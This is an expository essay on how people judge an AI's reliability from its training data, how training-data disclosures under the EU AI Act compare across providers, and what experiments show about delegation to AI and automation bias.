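Someone who cannot find out how often an AI is right may still be able to find out what data it was trained on. An AI tends to do well on cases that resemble its training examples, so the data give some idea of where it will be reliable. Judging reliability this way takes a step of reasoning that an accuracy figure does not require, and many people seem not to take it.

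### How the data affect competence

An AI can have good average accuracy and still do poorly for a small group. If speakers of a regional dialect make up a tenth of the cases, an AI that is right 90% of the time overall could be right only 60% of the time for them and about 93% of the time for everyone else. A user with half of their cases from the dialect group could then expect it to be right about 77% of the time.

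Training can produce a gap in accuracy between groups without anyone intending it. Most training procedures adjust a program to reduce its errors over the whole set of examples. If 90% of the examples come from one group, a change that makes the program 2 points more accurate on that group and 10 points less accurate on the rest fixes 1.8 errors per 100 examples and adds 1, so the procedure will tend to keep it. *Racial Bias in Automated Face Classification Models* (2021), a conference abstract from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that models trained on mostly white faces classified non-white faces poorly, while models trained on racially diverse faces did not.

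A group's share of the training data is only a rough guide to how well the AI performs on that group. A tenth of the data may be plenty if there are a million examples, but probably isn't if there are two hundred, and some small groups are easy to classify. A user who learns that a group is scarce in the data has a reason to test the AI on those cases before relying on it for them.

Training data can also include every group and still leave out combinations. In an interview for Rogers's *PSU study*, a newspaper article, Sundar gave the example of an AI that learns from pictures of dogs taken mostly in parks. It might label any animal against a green background a dog. Such an AI could do very well on more pictures of dogs in parks but fail on a cat on a lawn.

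For many systems, the training examples come with labels, the answers that the program should learn to give. If one label in ten is wrong at random, a program with enough examples may still learn the right rule, because most labels fit it. A perfect program would score only 90% on a test with equally faulty labels. Consistent mistakes do more damage. If the people labelling faces regularly mistake one group's neutral expressions for anger, the program will learn to do the same, and a test labelled by the same people will count its mistakes as correct answers.

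Training data may also become outdated. A chatbot that learned last year's tax rates can give a wrong answer this year, even though it is as capable as when its developer tested it. Users can anticipate this kind of error if they know when the data were collected, but not from an old accuracy figure.

### A dataset with happy white faces and unhappy Black ones

Chen, Jang and Sundar tested whether people without technical training connect skewed data with skewed performance. In the three online experiments reported in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), 769 people saw a prototype of an AI that supposedly recognised facial expressions, along with images from its training data. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes the twelve versions the researchers built.

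In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. The second tested what happens when the data leave out a racial group, for example by showing only white faces for both emotions. Most participants in these two experiments were white. The third recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants and had five versions of the data:

- happy white faces and sad Black faces
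- happy Black faces and sad white faces
- only white faces
- only Black faces
- faces of both races, with no link between race and emotion

If every happy face in the training images is white and every sad face is Black, a program can sort them all correctly by skin colour alone. It may then label a smiling Black person as sad and a frowning white person as happy.

Participants said whether they thought the system treated every racial group equally. Penn State reports that most noticed no bias in all three experiments, but gives no percentage. People mostly began to notice bias when the AI's results were unequal, for instance when it classified white people's expressions correctly and Black people's incorrectly. Black participants were more likely than white participants to see a problem in the data, especially when all the unhappy faces were Black. Sundar told Rogers that many people attributed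 even a visible failure to a one-time fault.

Sundar attributes the result to the machine heuristic and says that participants thought the system was simply doing its job of telling happy faces from unhappy ones. But some participants may not have noticed that the unhappy faces were all Black. Others may have noticed and still expected equal treatment because they assumed that an AI learns only what its makers want it to learn. A question about equal treatment can't distinguish these two groups. Pointing out the pattern would help the first group, but the second would also need to know that a program can learn any regularity that helps it sort its examples.

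### Cues about the quality of labels

People respond much more strongly to bad labels. For Chen and Sundar's *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* (2023), 430 people visited a website called Emotion Reader. The researchers told them that its AI had learned from nearly 10,000 faces labelled by volunteers, although no AI was involved. About half the participants then saw a sample of the faces with every label correct. The others saw a sample in which half the happy faces and half the sad faces had the wrong label. A program could learn nothing useful from those labels, because with only two emotions, being right half the time is no better than guessing.

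Participants rated the accuracy of the labels at 6.1 out of 7 in the good sample and 1.8 in the bad one, and they rated the good data about three points more credible. It made no detectable difference whether they had labelled a few faces themselves or watched someone else do it.

One group then saw the AI classify two white and two Black faces correctly. A second group saw it get both white faces right and both Black faces wrong. A third group saw no classifications. The table shows the statistical model's estimates, on a seven-point scale, of how much people trusted the AI's competence and reliability.

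| What people saw the AI do | Found the data least credible | Found the data moderately credible | Found the data most credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Classify all four faces correctly | 4.6 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Classify only the white faces correctly | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

Opinions of the data mattered most to people who had seen no results. Among them, trust in the AI's competence differed by more than two points between those who found the data most and least credible. This difference was half as large among people who saw the AI make four correct classifications, and it disappeared among those who saw it make two errors in four. People who haven't seen an AI's results can therefore use its training data to judge its competence, but a few results may be enough to replace that judgement. The AI that misread the Black faces was also wrong half the time, so the experiment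 cannot show whether people reacted to the racial pattern or only to the errors.

Participants' stated willingness to accept the AI's reading of their own expression followed a different pattern. Good labels made the data more credible, which raised this willingness by an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 points, even among people who had watched the AI misread both Black faces. Chen and Sundar suggest that people may have treated the errors as a one-time mistake, or given more weight to the data than to four examples. Willingness was low overall, averaging 3.1 out of 7, and nobody had to follow the AI's advice.

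The contrast with the skewed faces may arise because a single picture is enough to reveal an obviously wrong label, such as "happy" on a frowning face. In the skewed dataset, each face could have the right label, and people could see the fault only by comparing the two categories and asking which faces were missing.

### What people ask for and what changes their ratings

When researchers ask what would make an AI trustworthy, people often mention its training data. *In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) compared such requests with the effect on trust of promising the information. Its 320 participants each read two descriptions of decisions made by an AI or by a person with an AI's help. One was about a customer's meal plan and the other about a convicted person's prison sentence.

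The descriptions varied in seven ways, giving 128 combinations, and each combination received five ratings. The stakes were high or low, and either a human or an AI made the final decision. The model had been built by data scientists or automatically by software. People either could or could not examine how it reached its decisions. The other three differences were whether information would be available about how the model was trained and tested, what it had recommended for other people, and how confident it was.

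The table shows average ratings on a four-point scale for the five differences most relevant to the comparison. The last column shows how much of the variation in trustworthiness ratings each difference explains, after excluding the effects of the others.

| Difference between descriptions | Trustworthiness | Technical competence | Share of variation in trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information on training and testing → information promised | 2.0 → 2.4 | 2.2 → 2.6 | 10% |
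| High stakes → low stakes | 2.0 → 2.4 | 2.2 → 2.7 | 8% |
| Model closed to inspection → open to it | 2.1 → 2.4 | 2.2 → 2.6 | 7% |
| No information on other decisions → information promised | 2.2 → 2.3 | 2.3 → 2.5 | 1% |
| No information on confidence → information promised | 2.2 → 2.3 | 2.4 → 2.5 | under 1% |

In their written comments, participants strongly favoured information about the model's confidence, and one called a process without it "grotesquely unfair". But promising this information made no clear difference to average ratings of trustworthiness or technical competence. It raised ratings by 0.2 to 0.3 points when the AI made the decision alone and hardly at all when a human did. By contrast, participants rated the process higher when they could expect information about training and testing, which they also asked for in their comments.

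But participants never saw the information. Those who raised their ratings had learned only that facts about the data would be available, and those facts might have shown that the data was poor. The promised information also included the model's accuracy in testing, along with the source and amount of data. The promise of an accuracy figure may therefore have raised ratings as much as the promise of facts about the data.

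The comparison may also exaggerate the value of the promise. Participants in the other condition read that no information would be made available, which is more suspicious than silence. One wrote that someone seemed to be hiding something. The trustworthiness scale is also flawed. One of its four statements was that the decision maker needed more information about how the model was trained and tested, and agreeing with it lowered the score, so promising that information would raise the score almost automatically. This flaw cannot explain the whole effect, because the technical competence scale had no such statement and rose by the same 0.4 points.

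People who ask for information about an AI's training data may not be able to use it to judge the AI. A willingness to share that information may reassure them whatever the data contain, much as an open kitchen may reassure diners who never look in.

Some participants did infer the AI's likely faults from its training data. They had read that the sentencing model learned from historical records of crimes and sentences, and several objected that it would repeat the courts' past prejudices. These people already knew, or believed, something about how the records were produced, but viewers of the skewed faces had to notice the problem in the pictures and then work out what a program would learn from them.

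### Summaries for lay readers

Evidence suggests that a written summary of the training data can help people notice patterns they might miss in raw examples. Chen and Sundar cite a study by Anik and Bunt in which information about the demographics of the training data helped users identify biases in machine learning systems. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people who saw labelled data could not tell racially balanced sets from imbalanced ones. Readers given a sentence such as "90% of the faces are white" don't have to count the faces, but they still have to know why the number matters.

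A summary of the training data can also raise trust. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) reports an experiment with 597 people, some of whom saw signs that the training data, or the people who labelled the data, were racially diverse. These signs led people to see the system as representative, and those who saw it that way tended to expect it to be fairer and to trust it more.

People do draw conclusions about an AI from its training data when a summary states the relevant fact or when a fault is plain to see. These conclusions tend to be general and can go further than the facts allow. Diverse data are a reason to expect similar accuracy across races, but that accuracy could still be low. The diversity of the labellers is even weaker evidence because it doesn't show whether their labels were right. Chen and Sundar also describe earlier work in which people who expected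 an AI to be fair trusted it more even after seeing biased results.

These experiments mostly measured trust and perceived fairness. A stricter test would give people a summary of the training data, ask them to predict the AI's accuracy on particular kinds of cases, and compare their predictions with its actual accuracy. The income charts in Spitzer and Holstein's experiment don't provide such a test, because they described the task rather than the AI's training data.

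### What an ordinary user can find out today

Most developers of leading models disclose little about their training data. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. The index awards up to 100 points for disclosure, including 20 for disclosures about data. Several of these, such as the main public datasets and the mix of languages and subjects, would help a user judge what the training data covers.

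Companies scored an average of about 41 out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, down from 58 in 2024, although changes to the questions and the list of companies make the two years hard to compare. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A middle group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta averaged 36. The companies that disclosed most sell mainly to businesses, so people who use consumer chatbots usually have less information about the models they use.

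Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its models' abilities. So even users who care only about a model's track record can't tell how much of a good score comes from questions that were in its training data.

European law now requires some disclosure. Article 53 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, and obliges their providers to publish a summary of the training content. It is separate from the instructions that Article 13 requires for high-risk systems, and anyone can read the summary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the compulsory template has three parts:

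- **General information** identifies the provider and the model, and gives the types of content (such as text or video), their approximate amounts and the general characteristics of the data.
- **Data sources** covers public and private datasets, material collected from websites, data from the provider's own users, and synthetic data, which means data generated by AI. The provider must name the large public datasets and list the top 10% of the website domains it collected from, or a shorter list if it is a small company.
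- **Data processing** explains what the provider did to respect copyright and remove illegal content.

The summary is meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. A publisher can use it to check whether a model learned from its website. It gives a person deciding whether to trust the model some idea of what the data cover, but it doesn't include information on how accurate the data are or how well the model performs for any group.

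The EU's requirement that AI providers publish summaries of their training data took effect on 2 August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could not find a summary from any leading developer (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, 2026). The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the requirement in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent providers its first requests on 24 August.

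Many more summaries have appeared since then. By early December 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by researchers in Dublin, listed 80. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none that the researchers could find. The site grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. Its method comes from Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), which treats a summary as useful if people can find, understand and act on it.

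| Model | Provider | Transparency of summary | Usefulness of summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

These grades describe the documents and not the models, so a model with a poor summary may still be the better one to use.

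OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists only Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, under large public datasets. OpenAI describes its other public datasets in general terms, such as scientific and technical content and source code, and writes that it aimed for broad coverage of topics, places and languages. A Welsh speaker can't tell from this whether the model writes good Welsh. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which a state law requires, is similarly general about data sources.

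Many summaries leave out details that the template asks for. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found in August that no provider had listed the websites it collected from, and that most didn't state which version of Common Crawl they had used. The researchers also had trouble finding the summaries, some of which were several links away from the model's main page. A user who has never heard of the summaries is unlikely to come across one.

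The date when a provider stopped collecting data may be the most useful detail for such a user, since it shows which recent events a model could not have learned about in training. In its notes on the summary for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, the AI Accountability Lab reports that OpenAI gave no exact date, no full list of languages, and no account of which countries, regions or groups of people the data represent.

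## How belief in the AI leads to delegation

People who can find neither an accuracy figure nor a useful account of the training data still have to decide whether to hand over the work. If they want correct answers for as little effort as possible, they should delegate when

believed accuracy of the AI + value of the effort saved > believed accuracy of their own work

To weigh effort against accuracy, we have to measure both on the same scale. If a correct answer pays $1 and a person would give up 5 cents to avoid doing the task, the effort saved is worth 5 percentage points of accuracy. That person should delegate to an AI they expect to be right 62% of the time, even if they expect to be right 65% of the time themselves.

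Suppose effort plays no part in the decision, and the person actually gets 65% of answers right. They believe the AI gets 72% right, so they delegate and expect to gain 7 percentage points. If the AI actually gets 55% right, they lose 10 points. A mistake about their own ability can lower their accuracy by just as much, as the table shows for the same person and AI.

| Mistake | Believed own accuracy | Believed AI accuracy | Decision | Answers right |
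|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 55% | Keeps the task | 65% |
| Overrates the AI | 65% | 72% | Delegates | 55% |
| Underrates themselves | 48% | 55% | Delegates | 55% |
| Overrates both by 17 points | 82% | 72% | Keeps the task | 65% |

A person may delegate because they overrate the AI or because they underrate themselves, and an observer who sees only the decision can't tell which. Spitzer and Holstein's uninformed participants rated the AI favourably but rated themselves about as highly, which helps to explain why they delegated so little.

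*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) came close to isolating the effect of people's beliefs about themselves. Its 149 participants solved ten visual logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's payment. The agent was either another person or an algorithm programmed to do as well as the people in the room. Everyone saw a chart of the agent's past performance, so participants had similar information about the agent and differed mainly in what they thought of their own work. Each additional error that participants believed they had made raised their odds of delegating by about 50%. Their estimates matched their actual errors only loosely, rising by 0.4 for each additional error they had made.

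To delegate well, people need to know which cases they will get wrong, not just how accurate they are on average. According to *Collaborative Intelligence in Sequential Experiments* (2024), Fügener and colleagues found that people often lack this knowledge. In three experiments described in *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI*, people classified images and could improve their results by delegating to a more accurate AI, yet people and AI together did no better than the AI alone. They would have done better if people had been able to identify the images on which they beat the AI and keep only those.

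### Deciding before or after seeing an answer

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied a quiz tournament in which the same people delegated to AIs before seeing their answers and also evaluated answers that AIs had already given. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16, whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. At first the players knew only the AIs' nicknames, such as "Magicarp".

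In one type of question, a moderator read clues that became easier, and any human or AI player could buzz in. A wrong answer could lose the team points and shut it out of the question. A team that left an AI on therefore let it answer without seeing the answer first, and a team that no longer trusted an AI could mute it for the rest of the game. In the other type, the team first agreed on its own answer, then saw its two AIs' answers, confidence scores and explanations before making a final choice.

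Teams muted an AI less often when it had been accurate recently. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have with their AIs always on, but 73% of muting decisions came later than the ideal moment. That figure overstates the teams' trust, because Gor and colleagues calculated the ideal moment knowing how each AI would answer, while a team that knew nothing at the start had no reason to mute an AI until it had seen that AI fail. The AIs were also on by default, so leaving one on could reflect inattention rather than trust.

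Teams made few mistakes once they could see the AIs' answers. In the published version of the paper, Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.7% of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer and that AIs misled them in 1.5% of cases. But when one AI repeated the team's own wrong answer and the other AI was right, teams failed to adopt the correct answer 61% of the time.

In about half the cases, teams had no answer or weren't confident in the one they had, and they then adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. Under the delegation rule, even a sceptic should adopt the AI's answer here, because the questions had no list of options and a team without an answer had almost no chance of being right alone. Teams could therefore delegate this often without extreme trust in the AI. The AI was correct in 73% of these cases.

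One of the researchers also watched recordings of the games and coded the reasons teams gave for revising their answers. Agreement between the AIs accounted for 55% of decisions and the players' own knowledge for 35%. An AI's reputation accounted for only 2%, although recent accuracy was the best predictor of muting. People seem to use a track record mainly when they have no answer to examine. With an unknown AI, they would then have only their starting belief to rely on.

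A confidence score can help people decide whether to delegate to an AI when they can't see its answer. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), some participants decided whether to use an AI's prediction without seeing it, and they delegated more when its stated confidence was above 80%. Without scores, people relied on the AI about equally whether its hidden confidence was high or low, because they couldn't tell the cases apart.

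### Choosing whether to consult an AI

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, gave 2,040 people one short statement each about someone's weekend plans. Participants knew that half of all the statements were lies, and they earned £0.50 for judging theirs correctly. One group worked alone and a second automatically saw an algorithm's verdict. The third and fourth groups could ask for the verdict at a cost of £0.05, but the fourth never received it and got their money back. None of them learned how accurate the algorithm was.

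The algorithm was right 67% of the time, and people working alone were right 46% of the time. At these prices, the algorithm's verdict was worth buying for anyone who expected it to raise their chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points, and the actual difference was about 20. Only 31% of the third group asked for the verdict, but those who did followed it 88% of the time, compared with 57% for people who saw it without asking.

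The gap came mostly from accusations. When the algorithm classified a statement as a lie, 85% of those who had asked for the verdict called the author a liar, compared with 40% of those who saw it automatically. An accusation could cost the author a bonus, and participants who worked alone were reluctant to make one, doing so in only 19% of cases.

The figures fit the explanation that about a third of people trust the algorithm and the rest ignore it. Suppose that in the group automatically shown the verdict, 31% behaved like the people who had paid for it. The others would have to have made accusations about 20% of the time when the verdict was "lie" and 16% of the time when it was "truth" to produce the group's overall results. Both rates are close to the 19% among people who had no algorithm.

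Paying for advice may also make people more inclined to follow it. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that a free algorithm might attract more users who feel less committed to its predictions. Their experiment can't settle the question because they never asked the people who saw the verdict automatically whether they would have wanted it.

People who thought the algorithm would outperform them were more likely to ask for its verdict, as the delegation rule predicts. People's estimates of its overall accuracy did not predict whether they asked. Von Schenk and colleagues explain that people who thought well of the algorithm also thought they could beat it. But higher scores on their scale mean that the algorithm is better than oneself, so the positive correlation they report implies that people who thought well of the algorithm tended to expect it to beat them. In Advanced Science News' *AI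 lie detectors lead people to make more false accusations, study finds*, Köbis, one of the researchers, explains the low demand more simply by saying that people overestimate their ability to detect lies.

### Why delegators sound confident

An interviewer who asks only delegators about an AI will probably hear a lot of confidence in it. One possible reason is selection, where the people who already trusted the AI are the ones who delegated. Suppose people's estimates of an AI's accuracy are spread evenly between 50% and 90%, and everyone expects to be right 75% of the time alone. Only those with estimates above 75% will delegate, so the average estimate will be 82.5% among delegators and 70% among everyone, even if nobody changes their mind or exaggerates.

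A person may also delegate because they are tired or bored, then come to think better of the AI because they would rather not see themselves as careless. Or nearly everyone may believe in the AI, including those who do the work themselves for other reasons. Researchers could distinguish these accounts by asking everyone to estimate the AI's competence before and after they choose.

| Explanation | Estimates before the choice | Estimates after the choice |
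|---|---|---|
| Selection | Future delegators are already more confident than others | The difference stays about the same |
| Justification | The two groups are similar | Delegators become more confident, or the others less |
| Widespread belief | Both groups are confident | Both groups remain confident |

If people estimate the AI's competence before choosing whether to rely on it, they may adjust their choice to match the estimate. Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore left the question until the end of their game-show experiment, then recruited other participants to answer it before choosing. The early estimates were higher, so making a choice didn't raise people's opinion of the AI overall. But people may still have adjusted their late estimates to justify their choices. Participants mostly kept their own guesses, and justifying that choice would mean giving the AI a lower estimate.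 Comparing how closely estimates matched choices in the two groups would be more informative. If people justify their choices, the match should be closer when the question comes afterwards.

Researchers can avoid the problem by randomly choosing whose beliefs to change. Bhattacharya and colleagues did this by telling a random subset of the worst advisor's users how accurate it was. Those users followed it less, and neither selection nor justification can explain the difference because they were chosen at random. People's actual beliefs therefore have some effect on reliance. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* is consistent with this, since its participants delegated more when they expected the AI to be more accurate.

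An experimenter could also test for justification by assigning delegation at random and checking whether people who had to delegate came to think better of the AI. The lie-detection experiment included people who saw the verdict automatically, a suitable group for this test, but its published analysis of beliefs covers only people who had a choice. Those people stated their beliefs at the end, so some may have been justifying their decision to buy the verdict.

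### The reasons people give

It is hard to find studies that ask people why they handed a real task to an AI they knew nothing about. The closest ones ask about AI in general or, like the quiz tournament, about answers people have already seen. *If AI can do it, it should* asked 17 science and engineering students which of 28 tasks they would delegate and why. They were happy to delegate repetitive, data-driven tasks for efficiency, but resisted delegating tasks that had personal or social meaning. In an earlier survey, *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019), trust correlated more closely with willingness to delegate than any of the other three factors did.

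These surveys show which tasks people think are suitable for AI, but a hypothetical choice has no consequences. People working on a real task sometimes delegate for a reason that has little to do with the AI. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) asked 20 professionals to think aloud during a data-science task. A designer with little experience of such work explained, "as I don't know ... I will let AI do it." Such low confidence in one's own ability can lead to delegation even if the person has no particular opinion of the AI.

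### Motives other than competence

Saving effort can be a reason to delegate, but someone who enjoys a task may prefer to do it themselves even when an AI is clearly better at it. In the survey *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who worried more about losing fulfilment wanted less automation (odds ratio 0.80). Delegating to a colleague also takes social effort, such as having to ask and perhaps negotiate. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) suggests that people may delegate more readily to an AI because they avoid this effort.

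People may also delegate so that someone or something else takes the blame. Feier and colleagues tested this by letting participants whose payment depended on a decision reward or punish the person who had made it. When things went wrong, people who had relied on their own work received an average reward of 8.5 experimental units, compared with 13.0 for those who had delegated to the machine, a difference worth about €0.44. Delegating to a human did not significantly increase the reward (8.3 units compared with 7.3).

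This is weak evidence that delegating to a machine reduces blame more than delegating to a person, because a significant difference in one group and an insignificant one in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. Participants also didn't clearly take advantage of the leniency. Of those who could delegate to a machine, 56% did, compared with 46% of those who could delegate to a human, but in a sample this small the gap could be due to chance.

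Delegation can also create moral distance, a sense of separation between a person and a wrong done on their behalf. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) used a task that requires no skill. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and were paid according to the numbers reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6, so they could cheat by reporting high numbers. In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had to instruct a machine to do it.

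| How people instructed the machine | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| No machine, they reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each of the six numbers | about 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports for it to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

More people asked for cheating when they could ask for it less explicitly. In the second study, 801 participants had the same ways of instructing the machine but could also report the rolls themselves. About half delegated whichever method they were offered, although Köbis and colleagues had predicted that the dial and the example reports would both attract more delegators than the written rules. If people delegated to gain moral distance, the dial should have attracted the most. Moral distance therefore explains what people asked the machine to do better than it explains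 why they used one. Those who chose to delegate were about as honest as those who had no choice in the first study, so delegation did not mainly attract cheats.

Two further studies let people do the task themselves and also give agents written instructions. Afterwards, 74% said they would rather do the task themselves in future. In a supplementary study, participants who could choose an agent based on its past reports preferred dishonest agents. People can therefore use a track record to choose an agent for reasons other than accuracy.

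Even people who are happy with an AI's advice may not want it to act for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people which of three AI advisors they would use for various hypothetical tasks. They rejected all three 12% of the time when choosing one to consult, and 38% of the time when choosing one to act on their behalf. The advisors were the same in both cases, so a low opinion of their competence can't fully explain the difference.

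The delegation rule doesn't account for whether the person can undo the agent's action. This may be why the students studied by Pochampally and colleagues trusted their agent least with emailing a professor, even though a mistake in checking an assignment before submission had higher stakes. The students could verify the agent's check, but they couldn't take back an email.

### Trust and the quality of the finished work

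The professionals in Ma and colleagues' study used an AI coding agent to build a model that would predict which employees were likely to leave a company. The data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute. Without guidance, the agent tended to construct it from the same measurements it then used for prediction. A model built this way appears to be over 90% accurate because it is predicting something derived from its own inputs. Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11 made this mistake and none of them noticed.

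Before they began, participants rated their trust in AI and how comfortable they were delegating to it. Those who trusted AI more were more confident in the result afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), more engaged (0.62) and more satisfied (0.53), but their work was no more complete or valid. Because the trust ratings came first, participants can't have given them to justify choices they made during the session. An employer couldn't tell from the confidence ratings whether the model worked.

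Ma and colleagues also report that trust correlated with how well participants understood their own work. Expertise may explain this, because experts tended to trust AI more and scored 51% on questions about their work, compared with 22% for novices. The study was too small to show that trust is unrelated to quality. The researchers could grade only 17 notebooks for validity, so a correlation would have had to reach about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance.

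How much people delegated during the session mattered more than how willing they said they were to delegate. Those who left more decisions to the agent finished more of the task but understood less of it. Two designers submitted complete notebooks and then scored zero on understanding. Before the session, participants also rated how involved they usually stay when working with AI, on a five-point scale. The experts' ratings were about right on average, but the novices were about one point less involved than they had said.

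## How unfounded trust relates to automation bias

People who delegate a task to an AI can often catch its mistakes before anything depends on the result, but automation bias makes them more likely to miss those mistakes. Unfounded trust is a plausible cause, because someone who expects good work has less reason to check it. But people also overlook the errors of machines they know to be faulty, and a person can trust an AI without evidence and still check everything it produces.

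### Errors of omission and commission

Psychologists began studying automation bias in the 1990s, as computers took over more of the flying of airliners. In one flight-simulator study by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, every pilot who received a false automated instruction to shut off an engine did so. The same pilots said in interviews that they would only reduce an engine's power to idle after such an alert, not shut it off.

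*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation failed to detect it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. The pilots who shut off the engine made a commission error.

In an experiment reported by Skitka, 80 students did a simplified version of a pilot's work. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned these students that the aid could make mistakes but said that the gauges and map were always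 right.

The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, missed six and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. The table shows the average number of events that participants handled correctly. The report does not give the figure for unaided participants in the third row, but it follows from their other scores.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
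| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Participants did better with the aid overall, giving about eleven more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which appears to be the published account of this experiment, reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it, but that is true only of the twelve events on which the aid failed. If people responded in the same way to a less reliable aid, it would do more harm than good once it failed on about one event in five, although they would probably watch a worse aid more closely.

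### Attention and workload

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, which means monitoring automation too little to notice when it fails. They attributed both to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks cannot watch everything, so they tend to neglect the task that a machine seems to be handling. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they learn that they can neglect it without consequence.

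This fits the students' situation. The joystick needed constant attention, and they could put off checking the gauges as long as the aid alerted them to every problem. But the aid did not measurably improve their control of the joystick, so it is unclear what they did with the attention they saved.

Inattention easily explains omission errors, but people may also make commission errors because they read the gauge, see that it contradicts the computer, and believe the computer anyway. Skitka tested this by asking 70 students to imagine flying a twin-engine plane. The computer indicated that the first engine was on fire, while the gauges indicated that the second was failing. Across 18 versions of the problem, the students learned how reliable each source was and chose which engine to turn off.

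The students generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer when the two were equally reliable. People can therefore weigh both pieces of information sensibly when they have them in front of them, which suggests that the participants in the flight task had not looked at the gauges. The evidence is limited because the students had no other work to do and faced no real emergency, and the pilots' interviews showed that people don't always do what they say they would.

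A simple attention account also predicts that adding a second person should reduce errors. In another of Skitka's experiments, pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. But the second person also had to solve multiplication problems, so the pairs had less attention to spare than two people otherwise would.

### How unfounded trust can lead to missed errors

A high starting belief can reduce checking even when people have plenty of time. Checking an AI's answer is worth the effort when

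chance that the answer is wrong × chance that checking finds the error × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose an uncaught error costs $20, checking finds 80% of errors, and each check takes $3 worth of time. Someone who expects the AI to be right 75% of the time should check, because they expect each check to save 0.25 × 0.8 × $20, or $4. If they expected 90% accuracy, the expected saving would fall to $1.60 and they should skip the check.

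If the AI is right only 70% of the time, a check is worth $4.80 and both people should do it. After 20 answers, the AI will have made about six mistakes. A belief of 90% with the weight of 10 observations should then fall to 77%, which is low enough to make checking worthwhile. But a person who never checks doesn't find the mistakes, so their belief stays at 90%. It could rise to 97% if they count every unchecked answer as a success.

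The last step has the best support. When Jones and colleagues withheld the correct answers, people were about as willing to follow a chatbot that had always been wrong as one that had always been right. Bhattacharya and colleagues' experiment showed that beliefs affect reliance, but it does not show that trust reduces checking, because participants chose between two guesses and had no way to check either.

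Skitka's flight task comes closer. Participants who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions followed fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44. (The report's table of correlations contradicts its text, which states that people who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors.) Low trust may have led these participants to check more. But participants gave their estimates after the task and could not count wrong instructions they had not noticed, so the correlation may instead reflect how their errors affected their beliefs about the aid.

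### Automation bias without unfounded trust

Participants in the flight task underestimated their aid on average, guessing that it had announced 81% of events when it had announced 94%. They also knew from the start that it was imperfect. They still missed 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.2 for people without an aid, so overestimating the aid cannot explain this result.

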